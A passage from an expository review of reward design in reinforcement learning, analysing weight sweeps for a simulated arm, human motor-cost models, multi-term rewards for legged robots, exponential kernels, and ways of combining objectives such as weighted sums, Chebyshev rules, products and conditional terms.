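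They suggest that smaller weights on the bonus did better because the agent can collect it many times. This cannot be the whole explanation. If a large bonus made the distance term negligible, the agent should have behaved like one trained on the bonus alone, and that agent tracked well. The bonus-only result comes from a single training run, so chance may have played a part, though three of the four runs with bonus and effort terms but no distance term also tracked well.

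Psychologists, who use reinforcement learning to model how people learn tasks, had already studied the timing of reward. In *Learning to Choose the Most Effective Strategy*, Gray, Schoelles and Sims tried to model how people trade memory against looking things up when a task's design changes slightly. The standard mechanism in their modelling software failed to reproduce the trade-off, so they tried four other ways of counting a strategy's successes and failures.

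In *When, What, and How Much to Reward in Reinforcement Learning-Based Models of Cognition*, Janssen and Gray (2012) divide reward design into three choices: when to reward (at the end of a trial, after a subtask or at some other interval), what to reward (such as speed or accuracy) and how much to reward (a yes-or-no value, a few categories or a continuous scale). They varied all three in a task with 36 state–action pairs (combinations of a situation and a possible action). The choices led to very different learning paths and outcomes, and when the reward was given had the strongest effect. They also found little discussion of these choices in the literature.

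The arm experiments are consistent with that result, although they were not designed to test it. The arm failed to learn to use four buttons with a bonus that arrived once per press, but it learned to follow a sphere with a bonus at every step. The tasks also differ in other ways, since pressing a button requires force and the arm has to identify a colour. A cleaner test would change only the timing of the bonus within one task.

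### Varying the weights

Selder and colleagues used the exponential distance for the weight sweeps because the effort models had differed most with it. They started from the button-task baseline, which had weights of 8 for the bonus and 1 each for distance and effort, and changed one weight at a time.

| Weight varied in the button task | Values tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 8, 50, 100 | Low success at 0 and 0.25; 100% from 0.5 upward, except with the torque-change model |
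| Distance | 0.1, 0.2, 1, 5, 10 | Little effect above 1; failures at 0.2 and below with the acceleration model, and at 1 and below with the torque-change model |
| Effort | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 | Success begins to fall from about 2 upward, depending on the model; at 20 only the muscle model still copes |

Without an effort term, every tested bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 gave 100% success. The threshold between 0.25 and 0.5 is plausible given the size of the other penalties. The exponential distance penalty is at most 0.1 per step, so it adds up to at most 1 over a half-second reach to the next button. Pressing a button makes the agent incur that penalty sooner, and a bonus much smaller than the penalty may not make up for it.

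Larger bonuses slowed learning. Training converged after about 12 million steps with a weight of 8, 17 million with 50 and 24 million with 100. The 12 million figure may come from a different reward, because the paper labels that run with a number it elsewhere gives to a policy without a distance term. A designer who sets the bonus very high to be safe may still get a working policy but need twice the computing time.

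Selder and colleagues tested distance weights from 0.1 to 10, which is two orders of magnitude, not the "three orders of magnitude" they report in their discussion. Without an effort term, success hardly changed within this range, although with low distance weights the arm sometimes tapped a button with the back of the hand and needed several attempts.

The effort weights tested span a factor of 400. At the top of the range, arms trained with the acceleration, torque-change or jerk model could not do the task or pressed only the button nearest their starting position. At weights below 0.2, some agents kept awkward habits, such as struggling with the red button, and were not necessarily faster. In the tracking task, large effort weights similarly kept the finger out of the sphere, and the muscle model was again the least sensitive to the weight.

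The later study's effort weights look like multiples of each model's own starting value, so a weight of 2 probably does not mean the same thing for each model. The later study gives 1 as the baseline for all four models, while the usual weights in the preliminary study were 0.8 for the jerk model, 0.1 for the acceleration model and 0.01 for the other two. The preliminary study also tried nine weights for the jerk model, from 0.04 to 16, and dividing each by 0.8 gives exactly the nine values of the later sweep.

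With the preliminary settings, the penalty on squared muscle signals was about 0.0065 (0.01 × 0.649) in the torque-change model and about 0.0015 (0.01 × 0.1477) in the muscle model. If the later study kept these settings, the torque-change model had more than four times the penalty on muscle signals, even before its penalty on torque was added. The muscle model may have seemed more robust partly because it started with a lighter penalty.

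### Terms that agree and terms that compete

Selder and colleagues find that designers do not need a very specific set of weights. This seems to conflict with their warning, repeated in their design guidelines, that effort needs careful balancing against distance.

Both can be true because some terms agree and others compete. In the button task, the bonus and the distance term both favour moving to the correct button. Changing their ratio alters how fast the agent learns and sometimes how it touches the button, but the best policy still involves reaching and pressing. The effort term favours staying still, and if its weight is too high, staying still becomes the best policy, as in the point-mass model. A wide range of weights should therefore work when terms agree, but the weight of a competing term should have an upper limit.

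The sweeps do not show exactly which ratio sets that limit, because raising the effort weight from 1 to 20 makes effort larger relative to both distance and the bonus. Other runs suggest that distance matters in its own right. Lowering only the distance weight caused failures with two of the effort models, and a bonus of 50 could not replace a missing distance term. But the limit may also depend on the bonus, and finding out would require changing both weights together.

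The range of working weights also surrounds a good starting point, because Selder and colleagues took the effort coefficients from earlier research and refined them in pilot runs before the main experiments. A designer with a new body or a new effort formula has no such starting point, and the first guess could be wrong by more than a factor of 20.

The small number of training runs weakens some results more than others. If a reward function produces a good policy in half of all training runs, it would look useless half the time after one run, one time in eight after three, and less than 1% of the time after seven. The failure of bonus-only training in the button and pointing tasks is still fairly reliable, because it recurred across tasks and bonus weights. Finer comparisons are less reliable. In the preliminary study, with one run per reward function, the exponential distance gave the highest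 success rates in most conditions, but in the later study, with more runs, the plain distance did.

Another result from the preliminary study shows how easily a single run can mislead. Selder and colleagues report that the acceleration model is sensitive to the balance between its two parts, the penalties on joint acceleration and on muscle signals. When they made the coefficient for joint acceleration ten times larger, the hand hovered near the middle of the four buttons and pressed only one. But that run also used an overall effort weight of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.1. The acceleration penalty was therefore the same as in the standard run, where the hand pressed all four buttons, and the muscle penalty was a tenth as large. The agent performed worse even though the total effort penalty was smaller. The muscle penalty may have been helping the agent to learn, or this run may simply have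 been unlucky.

The finding that many weights work applies mainly to success rates and completion times. The researchers judged whether the arm moved like a person's by watching videos. They acknowledge that this is subjective and call for numerical measures. A video can reveal a button pressed with the back of the hand, but it is much less useful for choosing between two smooth movements that use different muscles, which is the choice an effort term is supposed to settle.

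### Where the effort terms come from

The effort formulas come from research on human movement. People's reaches look much alike, although an arm could make each one in countless ways. A common explanation is that the nervous system chooses the movement that minimizes some quantity. *A Hybrid Framework for Understanding and Predicting Human Reaching Motions* lists three classic proposals for that quantity: the jerk of the hand (Flash and Hogan), the change in torque (Uno and colleagues) and the variance in where the hand ends up (Harris and Wolpert). Others have proposed mechanical energy or the strength of the motor command.

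These proposals are hard to tell apart because several predict nearly the same path when a person reaches from one point to another. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) designed a task where the predictions differ. Twenty people closed their eyes and touched a tall vertical bar, at whatever height they liked, from five starting postures. Each person made 100 movements.

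The researchers then did reward design in reverse, starting from the known movements and looking for the cost weights that would produce them. They gave each of eight candidate costs a weight. A program computed the best movement for those weights, compared it with the person's average movement, and adjusted the weights until the match was as close as it could find.

For 15 of the 20 people, the best match was essentially a mixture of two costs, mechanical energy and joint smoothness (small joint accelerations). On average, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and smoothness about 35%. These shares differ from the weights. For one typical participant, a third cost had a noticeable weight but contributed less than 1% of the total because its values were so small.

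Smoothness alone best predicted the height at which people touched the bar, to within about 5 cm, compared with 8 cm for the mixture and 11 cm for energy alone. But only the mixture matched the curvature of their paths well. Smoothness alone predicted paths that curved the wrong way for some starting postures, and energy alone predicted paths that curved too much.

The evidence for a mixture is inconsistent. *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* tested a similar mixture on other reaches and reports an average error of 5.5 cm for the mixture and 6.2 cm for a smoothness cost alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did much better than torque or energy costs alone. Berret and colleagues themselves warn that a theory that lets the brain combine any costs in any proportions could explain almost every result and might be impossible to refute.

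The cost that best describes how people move may not be the one that trains most easily. In the simulated-arm study, the muscle model worked across the widest range of weights, but a comparable cost, the squared motor command, was among the poorest predictors of how people reached for the bar. Selder and colleagues note that in earlier work the acceleration model gave the most comprehensive account of pointing in mid-air, yet in their own experiments it was one of the more fragile. The comparison is loose because the tasks and arm models differ, but a high success rate is weak evidence that an effort term is realistic.

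### How much effort should count

Even if researchers agreed on the right effort formula, they would still have to weigh effort against speed and accuracy. The bar experiment could not determine those weights, because Berret and colleagues gave their models the duration of each movement instead of using the models to predict it.

Most effort costs favour slow movement. For a fixed distance, jerk is proportional to 1/T³, where T is the duration, so squared jerk summed over the movement is proportional to 1/T⁵. Taking twice as long therefore cuts the jerk cost to 1/32. With no cost for time, the best movement would be as slow as the task allows. Assila, Braithwaite and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting the kinematic theory of rapid human movement*, reach the same conclusion for costs based on jerk or on squared velocity, and combine both with movement time. They set the ratio between the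 velocity and jerk parts by hand, at 5,000 to 1, to bring the two to a similar size. A different ratio would make the best movement faster or slower. Their model reproduced the speed profile of fast arm movements well, but they tested it on 29 movements by one person.

*Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control* explains that people have a reason to move quickly because a delayed reward is worth less and finishing sooner leaves time to earn more. They also have a reason to slow down because fast movements take more energy and are less accurate. A designer who wants human-like speed has to reproduce this balance with a few weights.

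That balance seems to differ between people. *Vigour of self-paced reaching movement* describes the hypothesis that some people move faster because their brains penalise time more heavily. In *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction*, people who moved faster than others tended to stay faster when a device resisted their movements. A single effort weight could then match the average person but few individuals.

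Researchers also disagree about whether models need a term that penalizes time. *Stochastic optimal feedforward-feedback control determines timing and variability of arm movements* explains the timing of simple pointing movements without one, using the mechanics of the arm and the variability of its movements. That model still includes a weight on variability, and it has not yet been shown to explain why people differ or why they speed up for a reward.

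Designers of muscle simulations still choose the weights themselves. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation*, trained a walking model with 90 muscles on a weighted sum of four terms: walking speed, squared muscle activation, joint limits and falls. They compared an agent that controlled every muscle separately with one that had to activate the leg muscles in groups derived from a person's walking. The agent with separate control earned more reward, but its muscle activity fell outside the range of variation between people for five of the eight leg muscles they checked. The agent with grouped muscles stayed within that range for all eight.

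## Walking robots: many terms in different units

Rewards for walking robots usually have many more than the four terms in Park and colleagues' walking model. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 terms for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, and 16 for GR-1, a humanoid. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses 17 terms to teach a four-legged robot to walk with an arm on its back, and more for the arm.

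The lists of reward terms grow because a speed command leaves most of the movement unspecified. A robot can reach 1 m/s by hopping, by dragging its feet or by shaking its joints in ways that would damage a real motor. Designers often add a penalty for each unwanted behavior they see. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, penalized contact with the calves because earlier policies scraped them along the ground when walking backwards. They also penalized exceeding a joint's position limit, with a weight of 100, after earlier policies had hit the limits for a single step.

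### One reward, term by term

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) trained seven simulated robots to follow speed commands over rough ground, using rewards designed for another learning algorithm. The table shows the reward weights for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 37 controlled joints and a policy that acts 50 times a second. Negative weights are penalties.

| Term | Weight | What it measures |
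|---|---|---|
| Termination | −200 | 1 at the step when the robot fails, for example by falling; otherwise 0 |
| Forward and sideways speed | 1.0 | Closeness to the commanded speed, from 0 to 1 |
| Turning speed | 2.0 | Closeness to the commanded turning speed, from 0 to 1 |
| Tipping speed | −0.05 | Squared speed at which the body rolls or pitches |
| Tilt | −1.0 | Squared departure from upright |
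| Torque at hips, knees and ankles | −1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Squared torque |
| Joint acceleration | −1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | Squared acceleration |
| Action rate | −0.005 | Squared change in the joint commands since the last step |
| Foot air time | 0.25 | Time the feet spend off the ground, which favours steps over shuffling |
| Foot sliding | −0.1 | Speed of feet that are touching the ground |
| Ankle limits | −1.0 | Distance by which the ankles exceed their soft limits |
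| Joint deviation | −0.1 (hips, arms, torso), −0.05 (fingers) | Distance from the default pose |

Only the two speed terms describe the command. The others describe how the robot should carry it out.

### What a weight of 10⁻⁷ is worth

The largest weight in the table is 1.6 billion times the smallest, mostly because of units. A speed term cannot exceed 1, while an acceleration measured in radians per second squared easily reaches hundreds of thousands when squared. If the designers had measured acceleration in thousands of radians per second squared, the same penalty would have a weight of 0.125.

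The next table multiplies each weight by a typical size for its term. The sizes are illustrative guesses for a G1 in mid-walk, not measurements.

| Term | Weight | Assumed size | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 1.0 | Error of 0.25 m/s, which lowers the term from 1 to 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Termination | 200 | One fall in 1,000 steps (20 seconds) | 0.2 on average |
| Joint acceleration | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 joints at 200 rad/s²: 480,000 | 0.06 |
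| Action rate | 0.005 | 37 commands that each change by 0.1: 0.37 | 0.002 |
| Torque | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 joints at 30 N·m: 10,800 | 0.0016 |

The termination penalty is now about three times as large as the joint acceleration penalty. Torque and acceleration have almost the same weight, but the acceleration penalty is 37 times as large. Torque has little effect on the reward here, and its weight would have to be about 136 times larger to reduce the reward as much as the speed error does.

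The termination weight needs a different conversion because the robot incurs the penalty only once. Perfect tracking earns 3 per step, so the penalty for a fall equals 67 steps of perfect tracking, or 1.3 seconds. A fall also ends the episode, so the robot loses all later reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, perfect tracking without end earns a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300, so the lost reward can exceed the penalty. Sabatini and colleagues' rewards for four-legged robots have no termination term, but those robots still lose their future reward when they fall. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, part of the simulation toolkit Sabatini and colleagues used, the termination term stays at 0 when time runs out, so a robot still walking at the limit incurs no penalty.

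Some software also rescales the weights. Zhong and colleagues multiply all of theirs by 0.005, the length of a simulation step in seconds. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* documents the same practice, and *task layer*, neverorfrog's notes on the toolkit mjlab, explains that it makes rewards independent of the frame rate. As in the button example, this scaling does not work for one-off rewards and penalties, such as the penalty for a fall, and it does not work for the action-rate penalty either. If the G1's policy acted 100 times a second, each command would change by about half as much per step, so the squared change and the penalty per second would both fall to about a quarter.

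### The exponential kernel and its hidden weight

The speed terms use an exponential kernel:

reward = w · exp(−error²/σ²)

The reward is w when the error is zero and approaches 0 as the error grows, so a large error cannot swamp the other terms as a squared penalty could. The parameter σ sets how quickly the reward falls. Sabatini and colleagues use σ = 0.5, and the formula of He and colleagues corresponds to σ = 1. With w = 1, the rewards are:

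| Speed error | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.02 | 0.37 |

The change in reward when the robot improves guides learning. If the command is 1 m/s and the robot is standing still, speeding up by 0.1 m/s raises the reward by 0.02 with σ = 0.5 and by 0.08 with σ = 1. Close to the target, the narrower kernel gives the stronger signal, since removing the last 0.1 m/s of error raises the reward by 0.04 with σ = 0.5 and by 0.01 with σ = 1. The signal is strongest at an error of σ/√2, which is about 0.35 m/s for σ = 0.5 and 0.71 m/s for σ = 1. If the command is 2 m/s and σ = 0.5, speeding up from rest to 0.1 m/s raises the reward by less than a millionth, so the robot has almost nothing to learn from.

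For small errors, the kernel is close to w(1 − error²/σ²), so it acts like a squared-error penalty with weight w/σ². Halving σ therefore has the same effect near the target as quadrupling w. For ANYmal-D, He and colleagues give forward speed a weight of 5, while Sabatini and colleagues give it a weight of 1. Dividing these weights by σ² gives 5 and 4, so the two rewards penalize small speed errors almost equally.

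*Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (Heyrman, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained robots to imitate recorded movements with a similar kernel, exp(−error/σ), which does not square the error. Across its three robots, σ ranges from 0.0005 to 2. For the four-legged robot, the body tilt term has a weight of 1 and σ = 0.01, and the foot position term has a weight of 1.5 and σ = 2. A tilt error of 0.01 (about 0.6 degrees) lowers the reward by 0.63, while a foot error of 0.01 (one centimetre) lowers it by less than 0.01, even though the foot term has the larger weight.

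Copying σ from another paper is also risky because the formulas differ. Zhong and colleagues start from σ = 0.25 and divide the squared error by σ², so an error of 0.5 m/s earns 2% of the full reward. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, also start from 0.25, but they describe a larger σ as a looser constraint and appear to divide by σ itself, in which case the same error earns 37%.

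Wu and colleagues change this tolerance during training. When they widened the range of commanded speeds, their four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, could not match those speeds on waves, stairs and obstacles. They then let the tolerance rise with speed and terrain difficulty, from 1/4 on flat ground to as much as 1/2 on stairs and 3/4 on obstacles. At 3/4, an error of 1 m/s earns 26% of the full reward instead of 2%, so reducing a large error still raises the reward noticeably. Wu and colleagues report more stable training and better performance on flat ground, but they also began increasing commanded speeds gradually at the same time, so either change could have produced the gain.

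### Energy and smoothness

Designers penalize energy use and abrupt movement to shape the gait and protect the motors. In 2021, Fu, Kumar, Malik and Pathak reported that gaits emerge when a legged robot minimizes its energy use. Wu and colleagues cite that study and two later ones, from 2024 and 2025, for the claim that energy-based rewards produce varied gaits and smooth switching between them. But the title of the 2024 study, by Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert, attributes gait transitions to viability, the ability to avoid falling, so energy may be only part of the explanation.

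The kernel affects how much an energy penalty slows the robot. Suppose walking at speed v incurs a penalty of kv² per step, and the command is V. If the robot walks slower than the command by a small amount d, its reward is about

w(1 − d²/σ²) − k(V − d)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best shortfall:

d = kV / (w/σ² + k)

With w = 1, V = 1 and k = 0.1, the best policy is about 0.02 m/s too slow when σ = 0.5 and about 0.09 m/s too slow when σ = 1. Widening the kernel makes the speed error almost four times as large, even though the energy weight is the same.

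A good test of an energy or smoothness weight would train the same robot several times, change only that weight, and measure the gait, the speed and the performance on hardware. None of the recent robot papers discussed here reports such a test. The nearest evidence comes from designers' remarks and from comparisons that change several things at once:

- Dowdy and Chagas Vaz gave action smoothness and joint deviation higher weights than other work had, and say this helped at high speeds. They give no figures for the comparison. Their policy did work on a real Unitree Go1, where it reached 2 m/s and recovered from three kicks.
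- For fast running on flat ground, Wu and colleagues doubled the weight on forward speed, which halves the relative weight of any penalty left unchanged. The real robot reached 4 m/s. They also put more weight on body height and added a term for symmetrical hips, so the result says little about any single weight.
- Sabatini and colleagues found that high reward on the G1 did not always mean natural movement, and they suggest revisiting the reward. The tiny torque penalty may be one reason, although they did not test this.

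Moving a policy to a real robot adds another difficulty, because designers tune these penalties on simulated movements. Wu and colleagues took a policy that had scored well in training but performed much worse on the real robot, and compared measurements from two simulators with measurements from the robot. The training simulator's motion-quality measurements differed from the robot's by 0.038 on average, and the second simulator's by 0.012. A smoothness weight that looks right in the training simulator may therefore be wrong for the robot, and checking the policy in another simulator is an easy way to find out.

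### Changing penalties during training

Squared terms penalize a robot most before it has learned to walk. Sabatini and colleagues' reward for the Unitree A1, Go1 and Go2 gives squared joint acceleration a weight of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. If all 12 joints accelerate at 200 rad/s², the penalty is 0.12 per step. If an untrained policy accelerates them at 1,000 rad/s², the penalty is 3, more than the maximum of 2.25 for perfect speed tracking. The robot could then increase its return by standing still or by falling quickly, since a fall would stop the losses and this reward has no termination penalty.

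Increasing the penalty during training, as Knox and colleagues proposed for collisions, would help here too. At a tenth of its final weight, the acceleration penalty on the jerking robot would be 0.3, so the tracking reward could outweigh it.

He et al. add some penalties only after the robot can walk. In a second stage of training, they penalize joint movement while the robot stands, to improve its standing on real hardware. They report that two-stage training works better than training on all terrains or with sensor noise from the start, but those comparisons changed the terrain and the noise, not the timing of the standing penalties.

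Other schedules follow changes in the task. Zhong and colleagues lower the weight on forward speed from 1 to 0.7 and raise the posture penalty from 5 to 10 when their robot begins to use its arm. Posture then counts almost three times as much relative to speed as it did before. Wu and colleagues instead fade their penalty on vertical speed to zero once the robot walks stably, because a robot on uneven ground has to move up and down.

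These schedules have plausible reasons behind them, but neither paper compares its schedule with a run that used the final weights throughout.

### The same weights on different machines

Sabatini and colleagues use one set of weights for three four-legged Unitree robots, another for two ANYmals, and a separate set for each of two humanoids. The table leaves out the minus signs on penalties.

| Term | A1, Go1, Go2 | ANYmal B, D | H1 humanoid | G1 humanoid |
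|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Turning speed | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Squared torque | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | none | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Squared joint acceleration | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Action rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Foot air time | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Termination | none | none | 200 | 200 |

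Some of these differences come from the robots' bodies. The ANYmals are heavier than the Unitree quadrupeds and need more torque. Because the term squares the torque, a penalty weight 20 times smaller gives the same penalty when the torques are about 4.5 times larger. Body size cannot plausibly explain the G1's penalty weight, which is more than 1,300 times smaller than the A1's. The two penalties would match only if the G1's torques were about 37 times larger. The G1's designers appear to have almost disabled the term, and the H1's reward omits it.

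One set of weights worked for three similar robots, but it may not be the best set for any of them. Sabatini and colleagues did not train one robot with another's reward, so their results don't show whether the humanoids needed different weights. A proper comparison would require training every robot with every set and judging the policies on speed error and falls. Total reward can't be compared across sets because each set of weights defines its own scale.

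Designers also choose different weights for the same robot. For the Go1, Sabatini and colleagues penalize the squared joint acceleration with a weight of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, while Dowdy and Chagas Vaz penalize its magnitude with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The two penalties are equal at 800 rad/s². Dowdy and Chagas Vaz also weight forward speed at 5, compared with 1.5 for Sabatini and colleagues. When each penalty is divided by its paper's forward-speed weight, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's is larger below 240 rad/s² and smaller above it. Differences between published reward weights can therefore reflect the designers' habits as much as the robots.

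Some rewards carry over between humanoids. In *FALCON*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used the same reward to train the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1 to walk while pulling carts, carrying loads and opening doors. Both policies worked on real robots, although the detailed measurements are for the G1 only. Both robots are fairly small, which probably helped. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the training to each robot by calculating the forces on its hands from the torque limits of its arm joints, so a weaker robot trained against smaller forces.

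## Other ways to combine terms

Reward functions for driving and robotics are mostly weighted sums of their terms. A weighted sum is easy to write, and ordinary algorithms can maximize it because its return equals the weighted sum of the terms' individual returns. But some compromises between terms can't be achieved with any choice of weights.

### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a designer scores policies on accuracy and speed, each from 0 to 1, and only three policies are available:

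- The careful policy scores (1, 0).
- The balanced policy scores (0.45, 0.45).
- The hasty policy scores (0, 1).

If accuracy has a weight of w and speed has a weight of 1 − w, the careful policy earns w, the hasty one earns 1 − w, and the balanced one earns 0.45 whatever w is. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme policies always beats the balanced one. As w rises past 0.5, the best policy switches directly from hasty to careful.

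Yet the balanced policy is on the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. A weighted sum of objectives, called *linear scalarisation*, finds only the policies that lie furthest out in some direction when plotted by their scores. It misses the balanced policy, which lies below the line between the other two. If the balanced policy scored 0.55 on both objectives, any w between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it.

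*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine owner with three sites. Two sites each have a different mineral, and the third has both in smaller amounts. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, but it may not be the most valuable site at any pair of prices.

The point-mass agent has a similar gap. With a bonus of 0.6 and a target at 0.3, it either makes a movement lasting about 0.45 or less, or stays still. A movement lasting 0.55 would take about 45% less effort than one lasting 0.45, but no effort weight makes it the best option, because staying still becomes better first as the weight increases.

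Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured the problem in a small game where a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasures are further away and each step carries a penalty of 1, which gives ten optimal trade-offs between value and time. They trained an agent with 11 different weightings, but the weighted sum produced only two of the ten trade-offs, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one.

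Another method, the Chebyshev rule, minimizes the largest weighted shortfall of any objective from its best possible value. With equal weights, it would choose the balanced policy above, whose largest shortfall is 0.55 instead of 1. In the submarine game, the rule found three trade-offs, while an algorithm that keeps a whole set of trade-offs instead of reducing each to one number found nine.

In their other test, where an agent collects three kinds of object in a larger world, the weighted sum found more trade-offs than the Chebyshev rule, and the set-keeping algorithm could not handle the number of situations. How much a weighted sum misses therefore depends on the shape of the front, which a designer seldom knows in advance.

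### Flipping a coin

A good reply to the three-policy example is that the agent could flip a fair coin before each run to choose between the careful and hasty policies. Its average scores would be (0.5, 0.5), which beat the balanced policy on both objectives.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version. Every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some set of positive weights if policies may be stochastic, but weighted sums can miss some of them if policies must be deterministic. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) keeps linear weights for similar reasons.

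But the weights may not determine which mixture the agent learns. At w = 0.5, the careful policy, the hasty policy and every mixture of them earn 0.5, so training could end with any of them. Qiu and colleagues prefer the Chebyshev rule partly because, under it, different weights select different mixtures.

Flipping a coin also balances accuracy and speed only on average, since every run is either completely inaccurate or as slow as possible. Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, separates two goals: a good average outcome over many runs, and a good outcome within each run. If a designer measures balance by multiplying accuracy by speed, the coin-flipper scores 0 in every run. But averaging its accuracy and speed over many runs before multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is better than the balanced policy's 0.2025.

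So the limit of weighted sums matters when each run has to be balanced or the policy must not be random. The 2014 survey notes that choosing a patient's treatment at random may be inappropriate. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends random policies for fairness between objectives, but these are also fair only on average.

Alternating between options can sometimes replace choosing between them at random. In an example that the survey adapts from White, an agent chooses at every step between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If γ is above 0.5, alternating between the first two gives a higher return on both objectives than repeating the third. This balances the objectives within a single run without randomness, but the agent has to remember which option it chose last, and the task has to allow switching, which rules out cases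 such as a surgeon choosing between two operations.

### Multiplying the terms

A designer who wants every requirement met at once can multiply the terms. *dm_control* (2020), a widely used set of simulated control tasks, keeps its rewards between 0 and 1, and its terms stay in that range whether a designer averages or multiplies them. *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the reward for a two-legged walker as

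r = f_height × f_speed

When a walker's reward is a height term multiplied by a movement term, standing at full height without moving earns little or nothing, whereas averaging the two terms would give it about half the maximum. *Sim-Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation* (2023) compares multiplying rewards to a smooth version of the logical AND, and cites earlier work in which multiplying rewards led to better training and more consistent policies than adding them.

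In a product, multiplying one factor by ten makes the whole reward ten times larger and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the designer has to raise a term to a power to make it count more. The terms trade off by percentages instead of by fixed amounts. In f₁² × f₂, a 1% fall in f₁ lowers the reward about as much as a 2% fall in f₂.

The main weakness of multiplying terms is that when one factor is close to zero, changes in the others barely affect the reward. Suppose an untrained walker has a speed term of 0.01. Raising its height term from 0.2 to 0.8 adds only 0.006 to the product, but would add 0.3 to the average. A walker that has to stand before it can walk therefore gets almost no signal for learning to stand. The factors also have to be non-negative, since two negative terms would multiply to a positive reward.

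Designers can repair this with a floor under one of the factors. For a walker that has to run, dm_control uses

r = (3·stand + upright)/4 × (5·move + 1)/6

where all three terms lie between 0 and 1. A walker with perfect posture and no speed still earns 1/6, so it has a reason to stand up. But Yu, Wu and Ke (2026), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, found that a policy trained on this reward kept its torso upright and failed to stand tall enough, even though standing height has three times the weight of uprightness.

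The formula permits that trade. An upright walker at full height with a speed term of 0.7 earns 0.75. If stooping lowers its height term to 0.8 and raises its speed term to 0.9, it earns about 0.78. The floors and the inner sum reintroduce the exchange rates between terms that multiplication was meant to remove.

It also matters whether the designer multiplies at each step or at the end of a run. Rewards multiplied at each step still add up to an ordinary return, so standard algorithms work. A nonlinear rule applied to the totals can make the best action depend on what the agent has already collected. The 2014 survey describes an agent whose final score is the smaller of two totals. It has to choose between (4, 4) and (0, 5):

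- If it has already collected (3, 3), the first choice gives (7, 7) and a score of 7, while the second gives only 3.
- If it has already collected (5, 0), the first choice gives (9, 4) and a score of 4, while the second gives (5, 5) and a score of 5.

A policy that depends only on the current situation, not on past rewards, cannot choose correctly in both cases. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several nonlinear rules with PPO, a common learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. In theory, some of these rules could reach compromises that a weighted sum misses, but they failed in practice. One variant, for example, used returns from actual runs instead of estimates, and the results varied too much from run to run for PPO's limit to control.

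### Paying a term only under a condition

A condition is a product in which one factor is either 0 or 1. The designer rewards one behavior only if another requirement is met. For example, a language model may receive a reward for brevity only if its answer is correct.

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, describe such a term in Neuroflight, an earlier system for training drone controllers. The drone has to match commanded rotation speeds without working its motors harder than necessary. One term pays

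1000 × (1 − average motor signal)

but only while the tracking error is below a threshold. Without the condition, the drone could collect this reward by barely running its motors. With it, the drone has to follow the command first.

The drawback is a sudden jump in the reward at the threshold. At an average motor signal of 0.3, the drone receives 700 per step just inside the threshold and nothing just outside. Outside, this term doesn't guide the drone toward the threshold, so another term has to. Inside, more accurate tracking doesn't increase this term, so the drone may settle close to the edge.

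Neuroflight also effectively prohibited motor commands above the permitted maximum by penalizing them with a weight of one billion. Exceeding the maximum by a millionth brings a penalty of 1,000, equal to the largest reward the conditional term can give.

Of dozens of Neuroflight agents trained in simulation, only one was controllable on the real drone. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the designers had fitted the reward too closely to the simulator. They replaced it with a reward that multiplies normalized terms. Training time fell from nearly nine hours to under 50 minutes, and the main oscillation in the motor signals dropped from about 330 to 130 Hz, with a much smaller amplitude. They also changed the information the agent receives and the commands it practises on, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the new reward.

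### Strict priorities

Designers who do not want an exchange rate between objectives can rank them in strict order of priority. The agent then maximizes the most important objective, uses the next only to choose among policies that tie on the first, and so on. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens this to Asimov's laws of robotics.

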